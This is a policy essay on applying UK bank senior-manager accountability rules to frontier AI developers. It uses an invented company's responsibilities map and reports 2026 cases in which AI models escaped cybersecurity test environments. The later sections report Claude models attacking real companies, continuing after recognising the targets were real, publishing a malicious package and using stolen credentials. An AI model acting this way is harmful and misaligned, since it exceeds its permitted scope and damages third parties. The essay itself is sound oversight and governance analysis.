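Larkfield AI is an invented company that trains frontier models. Its chief executive runs the business, and its responsible officer carries out its safety framework. It also has a head of security, a head of research and a board safety committee with an independent chair. Each of them has a job description that looks sensible when read alone. A regulator now asks Larkfield to put the duties into one map, covering four activities:

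- internal deployment, meaning the use of new models by Larkfield's own staff before any release;
- evaluation environments, the closed computer systems in which staff test models for dangerous abilities;
- release decisions;
- reports of serious incidents to the authorities.

The first draft copies what the company's existing documents provide.

| Activity | Chief executive | Responsible officer | Head of security | Head of research | Chair of safety committee |
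|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | None | "Oversees implementation" of the framework | None | Decides when staff may use a model | None |
| Evaluation environments | None | Reads the test results | Secures "company and customer systems" | Designs and runs the tests | None |
| Release decisions | Approves jointly | Approves jointly | None | None | Can halt a release |
| Incident reports | None | Receives staff complaints about the framework | Reports security breaches | None | Receives a quarterly summary |

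In the evaluation row, nobody is responsible for whether a model can get out of its test environment. The head of research runs the tests and assumes that the security team has isolated the computers. The head of security protects the systems that hold company and customer data, and regards test environments as the research department's equipment. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments in 2026, in Anthropic's case because a configuration error had left a supposedly simulated environment connected to the internet.

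Larkfield's head of research decides when staff may use a new model, but is the wrong person to do so because their team gains most from using it early. The responsible officer's duty to oversee implementation is too vague to prevent this. Larkfield's framework also treats release as the important moment, even though a model with access to the company's code could do damage months earlier.

The chief executive and the responsible officer approve releases jointly, and the documents don't cover what happens if they disagree. If a release goes badly, each can blame the other for approving it. The committee chair can halt a release as a separate check on their decision, but only if somebody reports the disagreement.

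At Larkfield, two people appear to be responsible for incident reporting, but in practice perhaps neither would do it. Suppose a model escapes during a test and copies files from another company's server. The head of security may see a failed experiment, while the responsible officer may wait for a staff complaint that never comes. From January 2027, New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Larkfield could miss that deadline because two capable people each believed the other was dealing with it.

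Larkfield then redraws the map so that each duty has one owner.

| Activity | Who answers for it | Who checks or must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Responsible officer, who must approve each new model before staff use it | Head of research applies; committee chair sees every approval |
| Evaluation environments: containment | Head of security | Responsible officer can stop a test |
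| Evaluation environments: quality of the tests | Head of research | Responsible officer |
| Release: adequacy of the risk assessment | Responsible officer | Committee chair receives any disagreement before release |
| Release: the decision to go ahead | Chief executive, who cannot proceed without the officer's approval | Safety committee can halt it |
| Incident reports | Responsible officer | Head of security must pass on any breach the same day |

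Two of the four original activities contained two separate duties. Judging whether the risk assessment is adequate is different from deciding whether to launch the product, and once Larkfield separates them, neither executive can avoid responsibility by pointing to the other. The split also gives the responsible officer an explicit veto, which the old wording only implied.

The redrawn map also has weaknesses. The responsible officer now answers for internal deployment, risk assessments and incident reports. One person may not have enough time for all three, so a regulator should ask how many staff the officer has. Larkfield might move incident reports to its head of legal affairs. The map does not show whether the head of security can refuse a test that the research team badly wants to run. Supervisors can find that out only by talking to the people involved.

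Larkfield could have drawn this map without a regulator, as a sensible company would. A regulator's main contribution is to decide which rows the map must include. Larkfield's map omits training runs, so it does not show that nobody has the power to stop one. A company that chooses its own list of activities can overlook the awkward ones, whereas a published list of prescribed responsibilities would make every developer fill in the same rows. Officials could then compare companies and ask why one had given a duty to a board member and another to a junior manager.

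A filing requirement also makes it harder for a developer to let its responsibilities map go out of date. When OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026, such a rule would have required it to tell a regulator who was taking over each of the team's duties. Britain's new six-month reporting period would be too long, because an AI regulator would need to hear about such a change within days.

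### What approval would change for a responsible officer

A regulator assessing Anthropic's RSO would probably start with the RSO's other job, which in Kaplan's case was chief science officer. The fit and proper test already covers whether a candidate has enough time, and a regulator could ask how many hours a week the RSO's work takes and who does it when a research deadline is close. It would also ask who assesses a model that the RSO's own department built. Large banks must keep their head of risk independent of the business lines that take the risks, and an AI regulator could adopt the same rule.

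Financial interests would be harder to deal with. Senior staff at AI companies often own shares in their employer that may be worth far more than their salaries. UK regulators do not reject a banker for owning shares in the bank, and they control incentives partly through separate rules that make banks defer bonuses. An AI regulator that rejected every candidate with shares would exclude almost everyone with experience inside a frontier company. It could instead require candidates to disclose their holdings and bar the company from linking the officer's bonus to release dates.

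Conditional approval would suit such cases well. A regulator might approve a chief scientist as responsible officer for one year, on condition that somebody else assessed models from the scientist's own team. If Christiano's promise to step back from OpenAI matters in his government job were a condition of approval, a regulator could enforce it. Britain's experience suggests that a new regime should let companies propose conditions from the start, because regulators rarely impose them if each one requires a formal notice.

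Approval would also make it harder to remove an officer quietly. Anthropic's policy lets the company replace its RSO without asking or informing anyone outside. Under a regime like the UK's, the company would have to report the departure and nominate a successor for approval, and the regulator could ask the outgoing officer what had happened. A chief executive annoyed by an officer's refusal would know that the officer might describe it to the regulator within weeks. The company could still dismiss the officer, but it would have to explain the decision.

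The 12-week rule would weaken this protection. After pushing out a difficult officer, a company could appoint a more agreeable colleague as temporary cover, apply for approval nearly 12 weeks later and keep that colleague in place until the regulator decided. If the regulator had two months to decide, the cover could last almost five months. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so an unapproved officer could easily sign one. A rule for developers could let the temporary officer handle routine work but reserve release approvals for the board until the regulator had approved a successor.

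Notification alone would preserve some of these benefits. The regulator would know who held the post and when the holder changed, and could question the company. But it would learn that an officer was unsuitable only after they had started work, when removing them would mean a public dispute. This delay matters more at an AI developer than at most banks, because one bad decision about a dangerous model may be irreversible. That is a good reason to require advance approval for this post, even as Britain drops the requirement for less critical ones.

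### Could a regulator judge the candidate?

Many people who know enough to assess a responsible officer work for the companies that would apply for approval, and those companies pay more than governments. An official who has never trained or tested a large model may not be able to tell whether a candidate is an expert or only speaks fluently about the subject.

Under the old approval process, British regulators approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. In 2013 he told a parliamentary committee that the bank had assets of £3 billion, when the true figure was about £47 billion. His case shows that regulators can approve someone who lacks basic knowledge, even when officials are well able to test for it. It also suggests that a determined interviewer can discover serious ignorance without being the candidate's equal.

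Governments can hire some expertise. The FCA attracted hundreds of applicants for two senior AI jobs in 2026, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Bloomberg (EconoTimes, *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles*, 2026). That doesn't show how many applicants could have assessed a frontier developer's safety work, but it suggests that some people with AI skills want to work for a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, could also lend staff to an interview panel.

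Because the field is small, the assessors may be the candidate's former colleagues or may hope to work for the candidate's company later. The regulator would have to apply its conflict-of-interest rules to its own panel. It would also need to publish the grounds on which it can refuse approval, partly because a government could otherwise use the power to punish a company it disliked.

A regulator could ask for evidence that is easier to assess than general ability. The candidate could bring a risk assessment they had overseen and explain its weakest point, and the panel could compare the answer with what outside evaluators had found. The panel could also ask about a time the candidate delayed a project and what the consequences were. Because the job is largely to refuse things, that answer might matter more than the candidate's research record.

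The objection is strongest against treating approval as proof of competence. A company might present its officer as government-approved after a bad release, and its directors might question the officer less because a regulator had already done so. UK firms must reassess their senior managers every year, partly because an approval reflects an assessment made on one date. Approval would become outdated faster at an AI developer, since an officer who understood one year's models might not understand the next year's.

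## What does the law mean by "reasonable steps"?

Reasonable steps are what a competent manager in the same job would have done, at the time, to prevent or stop a breach of the rules by the firm. This standard applies after something has gone wrong, unlike approval, which tests a manager before they start work. The regulator has to prove that the manager fell short of the standard, and a failure in the manager's department is not enough to prove this. In 2012 a tribunal cleared a former UBS chief executive whose business had serious flaws, because he had dealt with problems as they came up. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank, for relying on a supplier's assurance about a new computer system without properly checking that the system was ready.

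### The duty of responsibility

Senior managers at banks have had a statutory "duty of responsibility" since 10 May 2016, and it now covers all the firms in the regime. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 defines it in *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*. The FCA can find a senior manager guilty of misconduct if:

- the firm broke a relevant requirement, meaning one imposed under the Act or under certain other financial laws;
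- at that time, the manager was responsible for managing any of the activities in which the breach occurred;
- the manager did not do what someone in that job "could reasonably be expected" to do to prevent the breach or to stop it from continuing.

The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) confirms that the regulator must prove all of these points. The PRA has a matching power and the same burden of proof.

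A manager can dispute the firm's breach even if the firm has admitted it, because findings in a case to which the manager was not a party do not bind them. A bank may accept a finding to end an investigation and earn a discount on its fine, while the executive who ran the business still believes nobody broke a rule. The underlying breach can be hard to prove. In *Richard Brian Fenech & Anor v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA had acted on the basis that a firm's pension transfer advice was unsuitable. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulators' decisions, found that most of the advice was suitable. It also made findings about poor supervision and allowed the challenges in part.

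To decide who was responsible for an activity, the FCA starts with the statement of responsibilities and the firm's responsibilities map, then looks at how the firm worked in practice. It can use minutes, emails, telephone recordings and interviews. A manager who ran a trading desk in practice therefore cannot avoid responsibility for it just because their statement omitted it. This follows the 2013 Commission's principle that the paperwork should match who held power. However, the duty applies only to people with a regulator's approval, so it does not cover an unapproved adviser who influenced the chief executive.

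Under the Act, the regulator has to show only that a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take the missing step, not that the step would have prevented the breach. This avoids a long argument about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody could settle with confidence in a large organisation.

The duty applies only when the firm has broken a rule. When the FCA consulted on its guidance, one respondent complained that the draft did not mention managers' responsibility to customers and society. The FCA replied that the guidance was about stopping firms from breaking regulatory requirements, and that a separate conduct rule already requires managers to treat customers fairly. If a bank does something harmful that no rule forbids, the regulator cannot enforce the duty of responsibility against its managers. This limit would matter a great deal for AI developers,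 which still write most of their own rules.

### The plan to make managers prove their case

As first enacted, the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 required the regulator to prove the firm's breach and the manager's responsibility for the area where it occurred. The manager was then guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. This rule became known as the presumption of responsibility.

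Both versions set the same standard of conduct, so the change matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a manager remembers questioning a misleading report at a meeting, but nobody took minutes. Under the presumption, she would probably have lost if the regulator doubted her memory. Under the present duty, the regulator has to show that she did not do enough.

Opponents of the presumption argued that it would deter good candidates from taking senior jobs. According to Mondaq's *Individual accountability the senior managers and beyond*, those who accepted would want higher pay or insurance against the added risk. The article also noted that Germany had successfully used a similar rule against executives. The building societies' trade body, the BSA (2017), called the presumption "fundamentally unfair". A comment article in The Independent disagreed, arguing that the presumption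 was never meant to make bankers guilty until proven innocent, and would simply have required them to do the jobs their banks paid them to do.

The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop the presumption, but the presumption still took effect for banks with the rest of the regime on 7 March 2016. Parliament passed the replacement on 4 May, and it came into force six days later, so the presumption was in force for only about two months.

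The argument about fairness was stronger than the argument about recruitment. A finding of misconduct can end a career, and a person facing one can reasonably expect the accuser to prove it. The best reason for making managers explain themselves was that they usually know better than the regulators what they did and why. Regulators can demand documents and question witnesses, so having to prove misconduct makes their work only a little harder at a bank that keeps good records. It makes their work much harder at a badly run bank with poor records, where they may most need to act.

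Bankers' duties did not become lighter. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) noted that the PRA's statement of what it expected from managers remained a valid guide, although the PRA had written it with the presumption in mind. The column also advised managers that an accurate statement of responsibilities and responsibilities map had become essential. More than one manager could be liable for the same breach.

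### The conduct rules

A senior manager can commit misconduct under the Act in three ways: by breaching the duty of responsibility, by breaking one of the regulators' conduct rules, or by being knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm. The FCA can rely on one or more of these grounds.

The conduct rules bind senior managers directly. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for is effectively controlled and complies with regulatory requirements. They must also take reasonable steps to delegate only to appropriate people and to oversee their work. Other conduct rules cover matters such as integrity, which was at issue in the FCA's case against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays.

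Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator must show a breach by the firm. The conduct rules concentrate on what the manager did, so a regulator that finds a clear lapse by an individual can act without proving every part of a case against the employer. Both routes use the phrase "reasonable steps", and a manager who meets the standard under one will usually meet it under the other.

The FCA reads the conduct rules more narrowly than their wording might suggest. *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of its manual on penalties, says the FCA will discipline a person under these rules only if they were personally culpable, meaning that their behaviour was deliberate or below a reasonable standard in the circumstances. If a manager delegates and supervises properly, the FCA will not punish them for somebody else's misconduct. A manager who takes reasonable care over the available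 information, reaches a reasonable conclusion and acts on it will not be in breach.

That last assurance applies to the conduct rules but not to the duty of responsibility. When the FCA enforces the duty, it considers whether the manager used information carefully and reached a reasonable conclusion, but doing both does not guarantee that the manager is safe from enforcement. The difference may rarely decide a case, but a manager who reads only the more generous passage on the conduct rules would be overconfident.

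### What the regulators look for

Under the duty of responsibility, the FCA considers what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that person's position, with that person's role, and in all the circumstances. The words "at that time" protect managers from hindsight. A warning that looks obvious after a collapse may have been one of many ambiguous reports the manager received that month. The word "competent" helps the regulator, because a manager who did their best but did not understand the job can still fail the test.

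The guidance lists 18 considerations, which are not exhaustive. Several concern what the manager knew or should have known. The FCA asks whether they knew, or ought to have known, about a suspected breach or a regulator's worry, and whether they made sure someone dealt with it promptly. This closes off the plea of ignorance that had frustrated the 2013 Commission, because a manager has to take reasonable steps to stay informed. The FCA may count it against a manager that they:

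- failed to get adequate reports, or accepted a poor explanation of a problem;
- lost track of an issue after delegating it;
- did not seek an independent expert's opinion when one was appropriate;
- let the business expand or reorganise without a reasonable assessment of the risks;
- paid too little attention to unusual or highly profitable transactions, or to the people who made the most money.

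The item about profitable staff reflects a temptation for managers, who have little reason to question a colleague whose results make the whole department look good.

A manager may delegate if it is reasonable to do so. The manager must choose someone with enough capacity, competence, knowledge, seniority and skill, and then oversee the work effectively. Reporting lines for the delegated work, including any that run overseas, must be clear to staff. The FCA's *Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* adds that staff who report to two managers need an especially clear account of what each is responsible for.

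Managers must also, where appropriate, corroborate and challenge the information they receive and consider its wider implications. They should assess the controls they inherit when they take up a post, and monitor them afterwards. A manager who takes part in a collective decision must find out the relevant facts beforehand and contribute with reasonable care, so staying silent in a committee is a poor defence.

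The FCA's list has no separate entry for budgets or staff numbers, but resources still matter. A delegate without enough time lacks the necessary capacity, and a firm's controls must suit the nature, scale and complexity of its business. A manager whose board refused a request for more staff could cite that refusal as one of the circumstances, and would have a much stronger case if the request was in writing.

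What a manager could have done depends partly on the job. The FCA may expect less of a non-executive director than of an executive. It also considers how long the manager had been in post and whether the previous holder had left an orderly handover. One respondent to its consultation wanted to remove the outgoing manager's duty to help with a handover, arguing that many senior people leave on bad terms. The FCA kept the duty but said that what it could reasonably expect would vary from case to case.

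One respondent suggested that the FCA and PRA publish a combined list of considerations. The FCA thought this unnecessary and said that both regulators expect the same steps under the duty of responsibility. Neither regulator's guidance is a checklist, so a manager cannot be sure in advance that any particular set of precautions will be enough. The BSA said that achieving a consistent approach to reasonable steps had been extremely difficult. But a fixed checklist would encourage managers to complete the items and stop thinking. Managers do have one firm protection, because the FCA will not take action over behaviour that was in line with its published guidance at the time.

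### The chief executive who was cleared

John Pottage became chief executive of UBS's British wealth management business in September 2006. Between January 2006 and December 2007, employees on one of its desks made unauthorised trades in foreign currencies and precious metals across 39 customer accounts, according to RPC's *FSA's insistence on senior management responsibility tested before the Tribunal* (2011). UBS investigated after an employee raised concerns. In 2009 it accepted that its controls had been inadequate and paid an £8 million fine.

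The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the predecessor of the FCA and PRA, also decided to fine Pottage £100,000. It did not accuse him of any part in the trading. It argued that the firm's systems were so seriously flawed that he should have started a complete overhaul soon after he arrived. He ordered one in July 2007, about ten months into the job.

Pottage took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which cleared him in April 2012. The case came under the old Approved Persons Regime, but the central question would be the same today. The tribunal agreed with the FSA that some of the serious flaws existed. But as Hogan Lovells (2012) explained, the FSA also had to show that an overarching review at the start was the reasonable step for Pottage to take, and it had not. He had assessed the business when he arrived and had dealt with operational and compliance problems as they arose. City AM's *FSA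 loses case against senior UBS banker* quoted the ruling that these actions "were reasonable steps".

The FSA had shown that Pottage could have responded more thoroughly, but this did not make his response unreasonable. RPC's *Not so credible deterrence* reported that the tribunal did not consider his delay in starting the overhaul beyond the bounds of reasonableness. A manager can therefore choose any of several defensible courses, and the regulator cannot win by arguing that it would have chosen a better one. If the FSA had won, every new chief executive would have had a strong reason to order a full review in the first few weeks, whatever they found.

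The ruling did not allow chief executives to take what their staff told them on trust. Comsure concluded that a chief executive may rely on information from the heads of risk and compliance as long as he or she takes reasonable steps to probe and verify it. Pottage succeeded because he responded to the problems he found, then widened his response when they suggested a wider problem.

### The supplier's assurance at TSB

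TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell then bought TSB and planned to move its 5.2 million customers to a new version of Sabadell's own platform. SABIS, Sabadell's technology business, would build and run the platform. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, designed and managed the move and was the senior manager responsible for the relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB.

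The risk was unusually high because most of the change would happen over a single weekend, after which TSB would have almost no way to reverse it. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors with which TSB had no contracts of its own. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported several problems with the few services that had already moved, including defects that earlier testing had missed. That month the chief risk officer also raised the concern, in a report to the board, that TSB could not see the full risk from SABIS and its suppliers. TSB still did not formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

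Abarca asked SABIS for reassurance, and SABIS replied by letter on 5 April 2018 that some tests were unfinished but that it felt comfortable about the result. It also reported that three of its four most critical subcontractors had confirmed they were ready. The fourth replied on 10 April, and all but one of the four attached caveats about outstanding work. SABIS finished the remaining tests on 17 April, but Abarca did not ask for an updated letter from SABIS or firmer confirmation from the subcontractors.

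The board did not receive the SABIS letter. It had a 972-page memorandum in which one paragraph, signed by Abarca, dealt with SABIS's readiness. He wrote that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and that he was satisfied the confirmation was reliable. The move went ahead over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Customers immediately had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it.

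The PRA fined TSB £18.9 million in December 2022 for its part in the failure. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) on Abarca found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly. It described the letter and the confirmations behind it as partly "statements of good intention or expectation" rather than statements of fact about finished work. Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' answers critically. It was also not enough that the subcontractors' contracts met the PRA's rules, because a bank also has to carry out the oversight they allow.

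The PRA set his penalty at £116,600, 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It acknowledged that he had helped postpone the move from its original date in November 2017, and that he and TSB had always intended to wait until the systems were ready. The PRA penalised him even though he had left his senior manager post in August 2019.

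Most of the steps he missed were simple. He could have asked SABIS for a new letter once it had finished its tests, sent the old one to the board, and asked what the caveats meant. A formal reassessment of SABIS would have taken more work and might have delayed a programme that was already late. The PRA concluded that a reasonable chief information officer would have done more, given the scale of the move and the warnings from the earlier services. TSB had procedures, and its consultants produced more than 40 reports, but these could not replace a direct check on the most important claim.

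Abarca was in a worse position than Pottage in one important respect, because he put his own name to a supplier's forecast and passed it to directors who had no other way of judging it. A manager who vouches for an assurance takes on a duty to find out what it is based on. Pottage had acted on problems as they came to light, and the dispute in his case was about whether he should have taken larger steps sooner.

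Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) identified the TSB case as the first of its kind under the regime. The case is a weaker precedent than Pottage's because Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The PRA also relied on its conduct rule about regulatory compliance rather than the duty of responsibility. The duty would have fitted the facts, since the PRA had already found a breach by TSB and Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the work. But it would have let him contest TSB's breach, which was harder to contest in a case about his own conduct.

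### Process and outcome

Both cases were about how the manager had behaved. Pottage was cleared even though his business had serious failings. The PRA could criticise Abarca for relying on the letter and did not have to show that he had caused the software faults. The immediate causes at TSB were problems with configuration, capacity and coding, which Abarca had not personally created.

The outcome still affects whether the regulator investigates and how large the fine is. The PRA decided to investigate Abarca because of the disruption and its potential effect on financial stability. If the weekend had gone smoothly, the same letter and paragraph would probably have stayed in TSB's files. The PRA also took the length of the disruption and the number of customers into account when it set the fine. A careless manager who is lucky may therefore never hear from the regulator, which weakens the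 deterrent against rare but severe failures.

The TSB case also left open whether a regulator might in future hold a senior manager liable for failings by the people who work for them. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the senior managers certification regime* raised the question after noting that the PRA had made its findings directly against Abarca for his own assurance to the board. Under the FCA's guidance on the conduct rules, a manager who delegated and supervised properly is not liable for such failings. In practice the dispute will be about the supervision, and a manager who kept a record of the questions they asked, the answers they received and what they did next will be much harder to hold liable than one who relies on memory.

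## What would "reasonable steps" demand of a frontier AI leader?

A leader at a frontier AI developer would have to show the care that a competent person in the same post would have shown, given what people knew about the models at the time. This means checking how staff and suppliers contain dangerous models, following up warnings and recording the reasons for difficult decisions. The standard is easiest to apply to ordinary controls, such as keeping a test computer off the internet. It is much harder to apply to judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, because experts disagree about the evidence and the companies write most of the rules.

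### What rule would the company have broken?

The UK duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has broken a rule. Banks follow detailed rulebooks, so a serious failure usually involves breaking one of their rules. A frontier developer has far fewer legal duties, and its leaders could release a model recklessly without breaching any.

In California, the most likely breach is a failure to follow the developer's own published framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with it. But a company can publish more than one framework. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the definitions in SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks", and the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. If Anthropic skipped the internal criticism that its voluntary policy requires before a Risk Report, it would violate the policy the public knows best,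 but California might have nothing to enforce.

The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is broader and could cover a careless release. Hacking laws are less useful because, in Britain and the United States, the offences generally require a person who meant to gain access. A company whose model breaks into a computer by accident has probably not committed one.

A negligence claim does not require a breach of a specific rule. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. However, the claimant must have suffered harm and must show that the carelessness caused it, so a near miss would produce no claim.

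Britain's conduct rules offer another route because they do not depend on a breach by the firm. Under a similar rule for AI, the regulator would still have to decide what counts as good control of a frontier model.

### Where a standard of care could come from

A regulator would naturally start with the developer's own framework, because the company's leaders knew about it before anything went wrong. But if the regulator relied on the framework alone, it would hold leaders to a lower standard at companies that had promised little, and it could penalize a more cautious company for breaking a promise its rivals never made.

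A framework can also omit the relevant danger. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models that act against human wishes, and automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called it odd to leave out cyberattacks, although he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. The EU Code of Practice makes cyberattacks one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic has signed the Code, so its leaders could face a stricter test of their cybersecurity work under the Code than under their own policy, though the Code lets each signatory set its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

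Rivals' practice would matter too. American courts often consider industry custom but do not treat it as conclusive. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI leader could not excuse lacking a cheap and important safeguard by saying that no other developer had it.

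A competitor's safeguards can also raise the standard. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better than its own and would cost no more to adopt. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

In older industries, technical standards are the usual measure of reasonable steps. Aviation authorities require makers of aircraft software to follow a standard called DO-178C and to document the software throughout its life. An expert in an aviation case can therefore point to the step a manufacturer missed. The nearest American equivalent for AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework. Kierans and colleagues call it a strong foundation but want it to include detailed templates and written reasons for trade-offs between risks. In a policy paper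 for governments, Anthropic (2026) described the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as "young". Two honest experts might disagree about which tests a developer should have run, and a court would have no settled standard for choosing between them.

A safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI has proposed for training runs, would probably help a regulator most. Anthropic wrote something close to one in its August Risk Report, where it divided its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims and listed the argument's limitations. Claim 7, which Mowshowitz rejects, is that the company has considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. A regulator could ask the leader who approved the report what evidence supported Claim 7, and the answer would rest on reasoning that the leader had accepted before anyone knew the outcome.

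Safety cases can become a box-ticking exercise. Kierans and colleagues describe research that found serious safety problems had persisted despite formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A regulator would therefore have to check whether the leader had questioned the safety case, as well as whether one existed.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

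In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must get into another machine and retrieve hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access.

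In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company online and attacked it in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

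Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The company's first search had missed a set of tests with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

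In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to behave as intended, but it withdrew that reading in September. It had relied too much on the models' statements that they were in a simulation, and further experiments suggested that the models had discounted strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

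### What the manager in charge of the tests would have to answer

If a regime like Britain's had covered Anthropic, and one senior manager had been responsible for evaluation environments, a regulator would have asked the questions in the table. The table illustrates how the test works and is not meant to suggest that any individual was at fault. Anthropic has not published who was in charge of these environments, and its account does not establish what any particular person knew or did.

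| Subject | Questions for the manager | What Anthropic has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Who wrote down that the machines must have no route to the internet? Who set the limits of the exercise? | The two companies misunderstood each other about internet access. The prompts did not state which systems were in scope. |
| Supplier oversight | What did you require of Irregular, and how did you check its work? | Neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to detailed rules on isolation after the incidents. |
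| Testing | Who tried to reach the internet from these machines before the first run? | Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. |
| Warnings | What did you know about reckless behaviour by earlier models? Who read the logs? | Anthropic had published milder examples. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the event. |
| Response | How quickly did you stop the tests, find the victims and tell them? | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified those affected on 27 July. |

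The questions about testing would probably be the hardest to answer. Trying to open an outside website from a test machine takes very little time, and an undetected connection could do a lot of damage, so the reasoning in the tugboat case applies almost directly. The manager might reply that Irregular was the specialist, but the PRA did not accept similar reliance on a supplier from TSB's chief information officer. A manager who had asked Irregular for its connection test results and received convincing but false ones would be in a much better position.

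The manager would have a stronger argument that there was little warning. OpenAI disclosed only on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had not led it to expect behaviour this severe. Before OpenAI's disclosure, a competent manager might not have expected a model that could not reach its target to look for a real company instead.

On the other hand, Anthropic already knew that its Mythos Preview model had recklessly searched for users' credentials. In April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". A regulator would want to know whether the manager had pointed out the gap. If the manager had asked for engineers and been refused, that would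 help their defence, and the regulator would turn to whoever had refused.

The lack of monitoring would be difficult to explain. Anthropic started looking for incidents because a rival had published a failure of its own. In a follow-up letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office objected that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case, discovered later, extends the delay to about seven months.

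Anthropic's response is the best part of the record. The company stopped its tests within hours of finding suspicious transcripts, identified three incidents by the next day, and told the public within a week. It later gave METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Its first search was incomplete, and an early explanation was more confident than the evidence allowed. Both faults resulted partly from disclosing quickly, which a sensible regulator would not want to punish.

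Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are evidence of what was possible. They require a check of the environment before every evaluation, clear limits in every prompt, and live monitoring that ends a run if the model exceeds those limits. Testers must also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision. But a company's adoption of these precautions after an accident does not prove that a competent manager would have required them beforehand. The regulator could easily argue that for the internet check, but less easily for the newer precautions.

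In July Anthropic wrote that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which a company looks for the causes of a failure without blaming individuals. This encourages staff to admit mistakes early, and some might say less if an investigation could end a colleague's career. Britain accepts that risk for a small number of senior people, who are paid partly to take responsibility.

### Disputed evidence and changing rules

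Investigators would have much more trouble establishing whether a model was close to automating AI research than whether a test machine was connected to the internet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

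Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive other data, so the disagreement did not come from a lack of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

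Under the UK standard, a leader who decided the models had not crossed the threshold would not be at fault merely because METR read the evidence differently. The tribunal that cleared John Pottage accepted that a manager may choose any of several defensible courses. The leader would have to show that they knew about the other interpretation and had a reason for rejecting it. Revising a report after criticism would be good evidence of care. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, it published both its original review and an updated one, and expected the company to change the public report to match. A regulator would need to see the redacted material, because nobody could judge the decision fairly from the public version.

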